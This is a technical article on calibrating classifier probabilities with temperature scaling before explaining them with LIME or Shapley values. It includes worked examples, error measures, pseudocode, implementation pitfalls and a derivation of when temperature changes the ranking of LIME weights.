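# Probability calibration and temperature scaling before LIME and other perturbation-based explanations

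## How LIME uses a model's probabilities, and what calibration means

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of several classes, and usually gives a probability for each class. Perturbation-based explanations alter some of the input's features and observe how these probabilities change, to work out which features the prediction depends on. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is one of the most widely used methods of this kind. A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that predictions made at 80% are correct 80% of the time. Many classifiers are not calibrated, and because LIME computes its explanation from the classifier's probabilities, errors in those probabilities carry over into the explanation. A common remedy is to correct the probabilities first with temperature scaling, which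 divides the classifier's raw scores by a single fitted number.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed LIME to work on any classifier. It only needs to send inputs to the model and read the outputs, without access to the model's internals. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers citing the original by January 2025 and listed applications in healthcare, finance and manufacturing.

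### LIME on one image

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME on a photograph with an acoustic guitar in it. Google's Inception image classifier gave the photograph a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". LIME explains one class at a time. For the top class, it can be used to find which parts of the picture made the model favour "electric guitar".

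LIME first divides the image into segments, or superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. It can use any segmentation algorithm. The standard software uses quickshift by default, which divides one example image in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* into 72 segments (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021).

Next, LIME draws random masks, which are strings of zeros and ones with one entry per segment. A one keeps the segment, and a zero replaces it with a stand-in, by default the segment's own mean colour. The result is a masked input, and the fraction of segments replaced is its masking level. The software sets each entry to zero or one independently, with equal probability, and makes 1,000 masked inputs. It runs each one through the classifier and records the probability of "electric guitar".

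LIME uses a proximity weight to give masked inputs more influence the closer they are to the original. In the default software, this weight depends only on how many segments the mask hides. By Garreau and Mardaoui's formula, a masked input with 10% of its segments hidden gets a weight of about 0.98, one with half hidden about 0.50, and one with 90% hidden about 0.02. The coin tosses affect the explanation more than the weights do. With 72 segments, about 95% of masks hide between 28 and 44, so the explanation depends almost entirely on pictures with roughly half their content missing. The method in the original paper also draws the number of segments at random, which spreads the masking levels more evenly.

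Finally LIME fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the masks. It chooses the coefficients that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\min_{w_0,\dots,w_d}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\Big(f(x_i)-w_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_j\,m_{ij}\Big)^2+\Omega(w)$$

Here $N$ is the number of masked inputs and $d$ is the number of segments. The $i$-th masked input is $x_i$, and $f(x_i)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the class being explained. $m_{ij}$ is 1 if mask $i$ keeps segment $j$ and 0 if the mask hides it, and $\pi_i$ is the proximity weight. The intercept $w_0$ is the linear model's estimate for an image with every segment hidden. Each remaining coefficient $w_j$ is the LIME weight of segment $j$, which users read as that segment's contribution to the prediction.

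The last term, $\Omega(w)$, penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to allow at most $K$ nonzero weights, with $K=10$ for the guitar photograph. Solving that problem exactly is intractable, so they first choose $K$ segments with the Lasso, a regression that drives small coefficients to zero, and then refit the weights of those segments by least squares. By default, the image software instead uses a mild penalty on the squared coefficients, which Garreau and Mardaoui treat as negligible at 1,000 samples and about 100 segments. In the guitar example, the segments with positive weight included the fretboard, which made it understandable that the model confused an acoustic guitar with an electric one.

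Suppose a photograph has only two segments, a head and a background. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 with both visible, 0.7 with the head alone, 0.3 with the background alone and 0.1 with neither. Let all four masked inputs count equally. Garreau and Mardaoui show that under equal proximity weights, and with many samples, a segment's LIME weight is the average probability over masks that keep the segment minus the average over masks that hide it. They write it equivalently as twice the difference between the first average and the overall mean. The weight is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the head and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the background. With an intercept of 0.1, the linear model reproduces all four probabilities exactly. The weights are in units of probability, so the head adds 60 percentage points to the model's score for "dog".

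Only $f(x_i)$, the regression target in the objective, comes from the classifier. The masks are random and the proximity weights depend on the masks, so calibration can affect a LIME explanation only through this target. The target is normally a predicted probability. Ribeiro and colleagues define $f(x)$ as the probability of the class "(or a binary indicator)", and according to the documentation of lime, the Python package that implements the method, users supply a function that returns prediction probabilities. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of how segmentation affects LIME on scanned pages, still uses class probabilities.

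### Shapley values from the same queries

LIME's main relative starts from the same kind of masked inputs and combines the answers differently. A Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, is a feature's average effect on the output over all orders in which features can be added:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(x_{S\cup\{j\}})-f(x_S)\big]$$

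where $F$ is the set of all $d$ features and $x_S$ is the input with only the features in $S$ left visible. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a weighted linear regression of LIME's form returns exactly these values, provided it drops the penalty and uses a particular proximity weight. That weight is largest for masks that hide almost everything or almost nothing: with ten features, a mask that keeps one feature counts 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five. It also forces the values to add up to the difference between the model's output on the full input and its output with everything hidden, which LIME's own settings do not guarantee. In the two-segment example the Shapley values are again 0.6 and 0.2, because there the head adds the same amount whether or not the background is visible. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in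 *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, make the kinship explicit by writing both methods as one operation, a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of the model's predictions on every possible masked input. If those predictions are off, both methods take in the error.

### Logits, confidence and calibration

A neural classifier does not compute probabilities directly. It first computes one raw score per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and then turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

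$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{c=1}^{K}\exp(z_c)}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The outputs are positive and add up to one, so they look like probabilities, but they may not behave like them. The largest, here 0.67, is the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition of calibration. Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct, and at every other level the share of correct predictions should likewise equal the confidence. In symbols, $P(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p$ for every $p$, where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the confidence.

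This definition covers only the top class. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) also gives a stricter one, which requires that among all inputs given the same full list of probabilities, each class occurs as often as its probability in the list. The stricter definition is closer to what LIME needs, because LIME uses one class's probability on every masked input, and on many of those inputs the model no longer predicts that class. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 on the background alone and another class a higher one, checking only the top class doesn't test whether the 0.3 is calibrated.

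### Two measures of calibration error

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

with $B$ bins, $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ the accuracy and average confidence there. For 100 invented predictions in three bins:

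| Predictions in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.115. This model is overconfident in every bin, but the formula takes absolute values, so an underconfident model could have the same score.

Models can be overconfident or underconfident. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network was far more confident than it was accurate, while a small five-layer network of an older design was well calibrated. Overconfidence became the standard description of neural networks, but some newer models don't fit it. Minderer and colleagues found that several newer families of image model were both accurate and well calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found that still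 newer models tend to be underconfident on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt, which classifies 86.2% of the study's ImageNet test photographs correctly, had an ECE of 0.094, against 0.038 for the older and less accurate Vision Transformer. Whether a given model is overconfident or underconfident therefore has to be measured.

ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare because the papers bin predictions differently. Guo and colleagues define ECE with bins of equal width, Hekler and colleagues use 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Minderer and colleagues use 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, point out that these choices can change the result considerably, and that fixed bins tend to understate the true error because overconfidence and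 underconfidence within a bin cancel out.

The second measure looks at the whole list of probabilities. Take all inputs that receive the same list, find how often each class really occurs among them, and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from those frequencies to the list. The KL calibration error is the average over all inputs:

$$\mathrm{CE}_{KL}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P_{Y\mid f(X)}\,\big\|\,f(X)\big)\Big],\qquad D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{k}q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

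In these formulas $f(X)$ is the full list of predicted probabilities, whereas LIME's objective used only one of them, and $P_{Y\mid f(X)}$ is the list of true class frequencies among inputs with the same predicted probabilities. The error is zero for perfect calibration and has no upper limit. It penalises false certainty much more heavily than ECE does. Suppose a two-class model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.95. The ECE gap is 0.15 and the KL divergence is 0.14. If the confidence rises to 0.99 with the same accuracy, the gap grows only to 0.19, while the divergence triples to 0.43. Decker and colleagues use this measure because it follows directly from cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training.

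A model can have low calibration error and still be uninformative. Popordanoska and colleagues split a classifier's expected loss into calibration error and refinement, a separate term that reflects how well the outputs distinguish the classes. If half the photographs in a collection show dogs, a model that gives every photograph a dog probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its outputs don't help the user identify which ones show dogs. LIME would give every segment of every photograph a weight of zero.

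### A close fit to a wrong score

Both measures have to average over many inputs, because a single photograph either shows an electric guitar or does not, and neither outcome proves a prediction of 0.32 right or wrong. Decker and colleagues therefore treat calibration as a property of groups of predictions and base each of their error estimates on at least 5,000 samples. The 1,000 masked inputs behind one LIME explanation cannot serve as the group, because they all derive from one photograph and share its label. Checking calibration on masked inputs requires masked copies of many labelled photographs. Good results on unmasked photographs are not enough, because a model can be well calibrated on one population of inputs and badly calibrated on another.

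LIME's $R^2$ score can't show whether a model's probabilities are calibrated, because it is computed without true labels. The lime package reports this score for each explanation, and it measures the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the linear fit accounts for. Ribeiro and colleagues asked that an explanation be faithful to how the model behaves near the input, and $R^2$ is a reasonable gauge of that.

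Suppose someone tests the classifier from the head-and-background example on a large labelled collection of masked photographs. Of the photographs scored 0.9 for "dog", 70% show dogs. The figure is 60% for those scored 0.7, 40% for those scored 0.3, and 30% for those scored 0.1. Replacing the scores with these frequencies lowers the head's weight from 0.6 to 0.3 and the background's from 0.2 to 0.1. The linear model fits both sets of numbers perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1 each time, so a user who saw only the first explanation could not tell from it that the scores were miscalibrated. The weight of 0.6 correctly describes how much a visible head raises the model's score, but it is twice the amount by which a visible head raises the chance that the picture shows a dog.

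## Fitting a temperature on validation logits and giving the scaled model to LIME

In the head-and-background example, each of the four scores got its own correction, a frequency counted on labelled photographs. Temperature scaling corrects all of a model's scores with one number, the temperature $T$, which divides every logit before softmax:

$$p_k(T)=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{c=1}^{K}\exp(z_c/T)}$$

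Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling in 2017 to calibrate neural networks. They presented it as the simplest version of Platt scaling, an older technique that fits a logistic regression to a classifier's scores. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), the statistician David Cox had already used the formula in 1958 to test whether the probabilities of a two-class model were calibrated.

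### What T does to a single prediction

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A temperature above 1 shrinks those differences and brings the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 stretches them and pushes the probabilities apart. For logits of 2, 1 and 0:

| T | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
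| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| 10 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 |

As $T$ grows without limit, every class approaches 1/3. As $T$ approaches zero, the first class takes all the probability.

Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps the classes in the same order in every row, so the predicted class stays the same on every input, masked or not, and so does the model's accuracy. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-Based Explanations*, consider this property particularly important for explanations because the user wants to understand the original model's decisions. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that has this property.

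A higher temperature lowers the model's confidence, but it can raise the probability of a lower-ranked class. Increasing the temperature from $T=1$ to $T=2$ raises the third class's probability from 0.09 to 0.19. A temperature above 1 can therefore raise LIME's regression target on masked inputs where the model prefers a class other than the one being explained.

### From held-out data to an explanation

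The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
# 1. Labelled data used neither for training nor for evaluation
Z = logits(model, calibration_inputs)       # stored once
y = calibration_labels

# 2. Fit T
T = the T > 0 that minimises  mean over i of  -log softmax(Z[i] / T)[y[i]]

# 3. Check on fresh labelled data
Z_new = logits(model, check_inputs)
before = calibration_error(softmax(Z_new), check_labels)
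after  = calibration_error(softmax(Z_new / T), check_labels)

# 4. Explain the scaled model
def predict_fn(masked_inputs):
    return softmax(logits(model, masked_inputs) / T)

explanation = LIME(x, predict_fn)
```

The temperature has to be fitted on data the classifier was not trained on. A classifier does better on examples it has already seen, so a temperature fitted to them leaves the probabilities too close to 0 and 1, as *Probability calibration*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, explains. Guo and colleagues fitted $T$ on 5,000 held-out images for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and on 25,000 for ImageNet. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefov (2022) calibrated image classifiers in order to explain them, using 2,500 or 3,000 images per dataset.

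The network's parameters stay fixed, so one pass over the validation examples supplies all the logits the fit needs. The fit minimises cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true class. Training usually minimises the same loss, but can still leave the network overconfident. Guo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one of their training runs, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on those images rose. The temperature is unlikely to overfit in this way because it is a single number fitted to thousands of held-out examples.

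The check needs different examples from the fit, because reusing the same ones would make calibration look better than it is. Guo and colleagues measured ECE before and after scaling on separate test data, and it fell for 18 of 19 combinations of model and dataset. It dropped from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet. The exception was a news classifier whose ECE was already below 1%. Scafarto and colleagues checked five classifiers on 2,500 images at a time and found that errors fell from between 0.07 and 0.20 to between 0.02 and 0.05. All of these checks used unmasked inputs.

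The temperature-scaled wrapper changes only LIME's regression targets. A comparison of explanations before and after scaling should reuse the same masks, because new random masks would also change LIME's coefficients. Storing the logits of the masked inputs lets the user apply any temperature without running the classifier again.

### The condition at the best temperature

The mathematics is simpler in terms of the inverse temperature $\beta=1/T$. If example $i$ has logits $z_{ik}$ and true class $y_i$, the cross-entropy over $n$ examples is

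$$L(\beta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log\sum_{k}e^{\beta z_{ik}}-\beta z_{i,y_i}\Big]$$

Differentiating the logarithm gives $\sum_k p_{ik}z_{ik}$, the average of the example's logits weighted by its scaled probabilities $p_{ik}$. The slope of the loss is therefore

$$L'(\beta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_k p_{ik}z_{ik}-z_{i,y_i}\Big]$$

and it is zero when

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_{i,y_i}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k p_{ik}z_{ik}$$

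The left side is the mean logit of the true class, which does not depend on $T$. The right side is what that mean would be, on average, if the labels were drawn from the scaled probabilities. An overconfident model puts too much probability on the classes with the largest logits, so the right side is too large at $T=1$, and the fit raises $T$ until the two sides are equal.

Differentiating once more shows that there is only one such point. Each probability changes with $\beta$ at the rate $p_{ik}(z_{ik}-\bar z_i)$, where $\bar z_i=\sum_k p_{ik}z_{ik}$, and so

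$$L''(\beta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_k p_{ik}z_{ik}^2-\bar z_i^2\Big]$$

The bracketed term is the variance of the example's logits under its scaled probabilities, and a variance cannot be negative. The loss is therefore convex in $1/T$, and strictly convex unless every example has identical logits for all classes. It is not convex in $T$, because the curve flattens out towards $\log K$ as $T$ grows, but it still has no second minimum where an optimiser could get stuck. Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in about ten iterations, in a fraction of a second.

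Guo and colleagues also derive temperature scaling as the highest-entropy way to assign probabilities that satisfies the condition on the mean logits, meaning that it spreads the probability as evenly as the condition allows.

### A fit by hand

Suppose a two-class model makes ten predictions, each with a logit of 4 for the class it predicts and 0 for the other. Softmax over two classes is the sigmoid of the difference between the logits, so each prediction has confidence $1/(1+e^{-4})=0.982$. Eight of the ten predictions are right.

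The mean logit of the true class is (8 × 4 + 2 × 0)/10 = 3.2. Under the scaled probabilities the expected logit is 4 times the confidence, so the confidence has to be 0.8. Solving $\mathrm{sigmoid}(4/T)=0.8$ gives $T=4/\ln 4\approx 2.89$. The cross-entropy falls from 0.82 to 0.50:

| T | Confidence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.53 |
| 2.89 | 0.800 | 0.50 |
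| 5 | 0.690 | 0.53 |

Ten predictions are far too few to fit a temperature reliably. The best temperature would be 1.82 if nine were right instead of eight, and 4.72 if seven were right. If all ten were right, no temperature would be best, since the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero. A model that is right 80% of the time gets all ten right in about 11% of such samples, and the fit would then make an overconfident model more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro show that this happens with any calibration set that contains no errors. They suggest requiring $T$ to be at least 1, or adding a little regularisation.

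One temperature could correct every prediction in this example because all ten had the same logit. Suppose there are ten more predictions with a logit of 1 (a confidence of 0.731), and seven of them are right, so this second group is already close to calibrated. The best temperature for all twenty is about 2.57. It lowers the first group's confidence to 0.826, near its accuracy of 0.8, but it also lowers the second group's confidence to 0.596, well below its accuracy of 0.7. The cross-entropy of the whole set improves, while that of the second group gets slightly worse. LIME's masked inputs typically produce a wide range of logits, and the wrapper applies the same $T$ to all of them.

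### When the model returns only probabilities

Some models return probabilities without the logits. Temperature scaling still works. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class, and softmax ignores constants of that kind. Dividing $\log p_k$ by $T$ and applying softmax therefore gives the same result as dividing the logits, and it simplifies to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalising:

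$$p_k(T)=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_c p_c^{1/T}}$$

The probabilities in the first table are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. For $T=2$, we take their square roots, 0.816, 0.495 and 0.300, and divide each by their sum, 1.610. This gives 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, the same values as scaling the logits.

To fit $T$ in this case, the user stores $\log p_k$ in place of the logits. A probability rounded to zero has no finite logarithm, and scikit-learn's code, in a copy on GitVerse, adds $10^{-12}$ to every probability before taking logs. An interface that returns only the top few classes causes a bigger problem, because renormalisation needs the probabilities of all classes.

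### Whether current models need a T above or below 1

A fitted temperature $T$ above 1 suggests that the model is overconfident on the data used for the fit, and a $T$ below 1 suggests that it is underconfident. Cox described the probabilities of an underconfident model as ones that "do not vary enough".

Hekler and colleagues reported underconfident image classifiers, and *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* (2026) found the same in two networks used to detect disease in chest X-rays. The best temperatures for a collapsed lung and for fluid around the lungs were 0.805 and 0.746 for a ResNet, and 0.820 and 0.764 for a DenseNet. Temperatures below 1 indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues had found ResNets overconfident on small photographs, so the type of network evidently does not determine whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

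The same study then applied these temperatures, without refitting, to X-rays from a different collection. ECE did not improve consistently, and the models became more confident in their wrong predictions, because a temperature of 0.746 raises a confidence of 0.70 to 0.76 whether the prediction is right or wrong. The lack of a consistent gain in ECE matters more for LIME. Guo and colleagues assumed that the fitting data and later data come from the same distribution, and masked inputs break that assumption. Decker and colleagues address this with ReCalX, which fits a separate temperature for each range of masking levels.

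Large language models do not all err in the same direction either. Mattei and Loureiro, summarising earlier work, describe them as fairly well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning or when they reason step by step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) illustrates overconfidence with a model tuned on human feedback. The procedure above also assumes a model that scores a fixed list of classes. A free-text answer has no single probability to scale, as *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about medical images.

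Outside deep learning, the direction of miscalibration depends on the type of model. In scikit-learn's comparison, naive Bayes, which treats features as independent, tends to push its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Random forests average the votes of many decision trees and seldom give probabilities near 0 or 1. The introductory tutorial for the lime package explains a random forest, for which the best temperature may well be below 1.

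### Software support

Scikit-learn has offered temperature scaling since *Version 1.8* (2025), through the `CalibratedClassifierCV` class with the option `method="temperature"`. The default settings are poorly suited to explaining an existing model because they use cross-validation, which trains several copies of the classifier on different parts of the data, fits a temperature to each and averages the results. LIME would therefore explain the average of the new copies. In *Temperature Scaling in Scikit-Learn*, virchan, one of the feature's developers, recalls spending weeks on tests in which accuracy changed after scaling, which is impossible in theory. The cross-validation caused the change. Wrapping the trained classifier in `FrozenEstimator` prevents the retraining, and LIME can then use the calibrated object's `predict_proba` method directly.

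For neural networks in PyTorch, the `fit_logits` function of pytorch-ood fits $T$ from stored logits and labels. It takes at most 50 optimisation steps with a learning rate of 0.01, so it is worth checking for convergence. If the two sides of the condition on the mean logits differ noticeably, the optimiser stopped too early. R-universe's *Calibration of Binary and Multiclass Probabilities* (2026) describes probcal, an R package that covers both two-class and multiclass models.

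### Common mistakes

It is easy to mistake probabilities for logits, divide them by $T$ and apply softmax a second time. Probabilities differ by at most 1, so the second softmax flattens them severely. At $T=1$, a probability of 1 becomes 0.73 with two classes and 0.003 with 1,000 classes. Fitting $T$ on these numbers can hide the error. In the ten-prediction example, the fit would reach the correct confidence of 0.8 with a temperature of about 0.70, which wrongly suggests that the model was underconfident. Predictions with other logits would still be wrong. Scikit-learn avoids this error by taking logarithms whenever the rows it receives look like probabilities.

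Some two-class models in scikit-learn return one score $x$ per example, which the library converts into the pair of logits $(-x, x)$. These logits differ by $2x$, so the fitted temperature is twice the usual one, or 5.77 in the ten-prediction example. Inside scikit-learn, this temperature gives the correct confidence of 0.8, but a user who copies it into their own wrapper and computes $\mathrm{sigmoid}(4/5.77)$ gets 0.67.

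A wrapper can also omit softmax. Salesforce's *LIME for image classification*, which documents one image version, specifies class probabilities, as does the lime package. VisuaLIME, another implementation, specifies only the classifier's output for each class. A function that returns $z/T$ has the right shape and may run without an error, but the LIME weights are then in units of scaled logits instead of probability.

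The easiest mistake to miss is scaling the confidence shown to the user but not the probabilities returned to LIME. This can happen when one part of a program displays predictions and another calls LIME with the original model. The lime package's README, copied on Ecosyste.ms, explains the weights by subtracting them from the predicted probability. Its example subtracts 0.14 and 0.11 from 0.58 for two deleted words (the result should be 0.33, although the README prints 0.31). This works only if the probability and the weights come from the same model. Suppose that deleting a word lowers the logit in the ten-prediction example from 4 to 1. The original model's probability drops by 0.25, from 0.98 to 0.73, and the scaled model's drops by 0.21, from 0.80 to 0.59. A user who sees a calibrated confidence of 0.80 next to an uncalibrated effect of 0.25 would expect a probability of 0.55 without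 the word, which neither model gives.

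## Derivation: how a temperature changes LIME's weights

Dividing every logit by the same number looks like a uniform change, but it affects probabilities unevenly. For a two-class model, let $g$ be the difference between the two logits, called simply the logit below. The probability of the explained class is $p=\mathrm{sigmoid}(g/T)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dp}{dg}=\frac{p(1-p)}{T}$$

At $T=1$, raising the logit by 0.1 adds about 0.025 to a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.001 to a probability of 0.99. This flattening near 0 and 1 is usually called saturation.

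### Saturation

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, illustrates saturation with two redundant cues in a text, both of which support the same answer. Removing one of them might lower the logit from 4.5 to 2.8, which is a loss of more than a third, while the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. Applying different temperatures to the same two logits gives:

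| T | Both cues | One cue | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.046 |
| 2.5 | 0.858 | 0.754 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 0.711 | 0.636 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.611 | 0.570 | 0.041 |

The drop more than doubles and then shrinks again. A higher temperature moves both probabilities out of the flat part of the curve, which increases the drop, but it also compresses the logit change, and beyond a certain point this second effect is larger. A temperature above 1 can therefore make a feature look more or less important. The effect of the deleted word in the previous section, which took the logit from 4 to 1, also rises and then falls, from 0.25 at $T=1$ to 0.27 at $T=1.5$ and 0.21 at the fitted temperature of 2.89.

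Delaunay also shows saturation in a real model, a small language model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Given a note about a patient with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, the model put the probability that the patient needed immediate care at 0.987. Deleting any single word lowered this by less than 0.01, and the five words whose deletion lowered it most included "glasses" and "arrived". LIME did better on the same note, giving its three largest weights to "droop" (0.061), "slurred" (0.052) and "sudden" (0.032). LIME hides many words at once, so some masked inputs lose most of the stroke cues and the probability is no longer close to 1. Masked inputs that keep enough of the cues are still saturated, though, and the regression includes them too.

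### Three segments at different temperatures

Suppose an image has three segments, A, B and C, and a two-class model gives the logits below for the eight possible masked inputs.

| Visible segments | Logit | Probability, T = 1 | Probability, T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | 0.119 | 0.310 |
| A | 1 | 0.731 | 0.599 |
| B | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| C | 2 | 0.881 | 0.690 |
| A, B | 3 | 0.953 | 0.769 |
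| A, C | 3 | 0.953 | 0.769 |
| B, C | 6 | 0.998 | 0.917 |
| A, B, C | 8 | 1.000 | 0.961 |

Let all eight count equally. As in the head-and-background example, each LIME weight is then the mean probability with the segment visible minus the mean with it hidden. For A at $T=1$:

$$w_A=\frac{0.731+0.953+0.953+1.000}{4}-\frac{0.119+0.500+0.881+0.998}{4}=0.285$$

Repeating this for each segment and several temperatures gives:

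| T | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.344 | 0.155 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 0.285 | 0.192 | 0.382 |
| 2.5 | 0.170 | 0.195 | 0.290 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.078 | 0.103 |

A and B swap ranks between $T=1$ and $T=2.5$, at a temperature of about 1.89. A user who asked for the two most important segments would see A and C before scaling and B and C afterwards, although scaling doesn't change the model's predicted class for any masked input.

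Subtracting one weight from the other shows where the swap comes from. Masks that keep both A and B, or neither, cancel out, which leaves

$$w_A-w_B=\tfrac12\Big[\big(f(A)-f(B)\big)+\big(f(AC)-f(BC)\big)\Big]$$

where $f(AC)$ is the probability with A and C visible. On its own, A beats B by 1 logit. Next to C, it loses to B by 3 logits. At $T=1$, saturation shrinks the larger of these gaps to a probability difference of 0.045, while the smaller one is worth 0.231, so A comes out ahead. At $T=2.5$ the differences are 0.148 and 0.099, and B comes out ahead.

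The top and bottom rows of the table show the two extremes. With $T$ close to zero, the probability is 1 wherever the model favours the class and 0 wherever it does not (B alone is a tie and stays at 0.5), so LIME explains the model's yes-or-no decision. At high temperatures the sigmoid is almost a straight line, $p\approx\frac12+g/(4T)$, so the weights become proportional to those LIME would give if fitted to the logits. In between, the explanation reflects both which side of the decision boundary a masked input falls on and how far it is from that boundary, and the temperature sets the balance.

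Shapley values change in the same way. For A, B and C, the earlier formula gives 0.292, 0.199 and 0.389 at $T=1$, and 0.169, 0.194 and 0.289 at $T=2.5$. With three segments, the gap between two Shapley values is the same half-sum as above, so A and B swap order at exactly the same temperature.

### Why a swap needs interactions

In the example, A raises the logit by 3 when it is the only visible segment, but by only 1 when C is already visible. B raises it by 2 alone and by 4 when C is already visible. So C partly duplicates A and reinforces B. Without such interactions, a two-class model's LIME weights keep their order at every temperature.

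To prove this, suppose the logit is a sum of separate segment effects, $g(S)=b+\sum_{i\in S}a_i$, where $S$ is the set of visible segments, and suppose segment $i$ has a larger effect than segment $j$. With $d$ segments and all masks counted equally, the same cancellation as before gives

$$w_i-w_j=\frac{1}{2^{d-2}}\sum_{S}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S\cup\{j\})\big]$$

where the sum runs over all sets $S$ that contain neither segment. The two logits in each bracket differ by $a_i-a_j$, which is positive. Dividing both by $T$ keeps the first one larger, and the sigmoid is an increasing function, so every bracket is positive. Hence $w_i>w_j$ whatever the temperature.

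Some displays rank features by the absolute size of their weights, and that order is safe as well. The sum of two weights is

$$w_i+w_j=\frac{1}{2^{d-2}}\sum_{S}\big[f(S\cup\{i,j\})-f(S)\big]$$

and it has the same sign as $a_i+a_j$. A segment with an effect of +3 therefore keeps a larger weight, in absolute terms, than one with an effect of −2.

The proportions between the weights can still change. For example, if two segments add 4 and 2 to a logit that is −2 when both are hidden, their LIME weights are 0.622 and 0.241 at $T=1$ (a ratio of 2.6) and 0.356 and 0.166 at $T=2.5$ (a ratio of 2.1). As $T$ grows, the ratio approaches 2, the ratio of the segments' effects on the logit.

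The proof also works with LIME's proximity weights, because these depend only on how many segments a mask hides. Let $m_i$ be 1 if a random mask keeps segment $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi$ be the mask's proximity weight. From the closed-form solution that Garreau and Mardaoui derive for image LIME with many samples and no penalty, the gap between two weights simplifies to

$$w_i-w_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\pi\,(m_i-m_j)\,f(x)\big]}{\alpha_1-\alpha_2},\qquad \alpha_1=\mathbb{E}[\pi m_i],\quad \alpha_2=\mathbb{E}[\pi m_i m_j]$$

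They prove that the denominator is positive. The numerator again pairs each mask that keeps $i$ and hides $j$ with the mask that keeps $j$ and hides $i$. Both hide the same number of segments, so they have the same proximity weight, and each pair contributes a positive amount. The result also holds for ReCalX, the method of Decker and colleagues that fits a temperature for each range of masking levels, because two masks that hide the same number of segments always share a temperature. The argument about absolute size does not apply when the weights are unequal.

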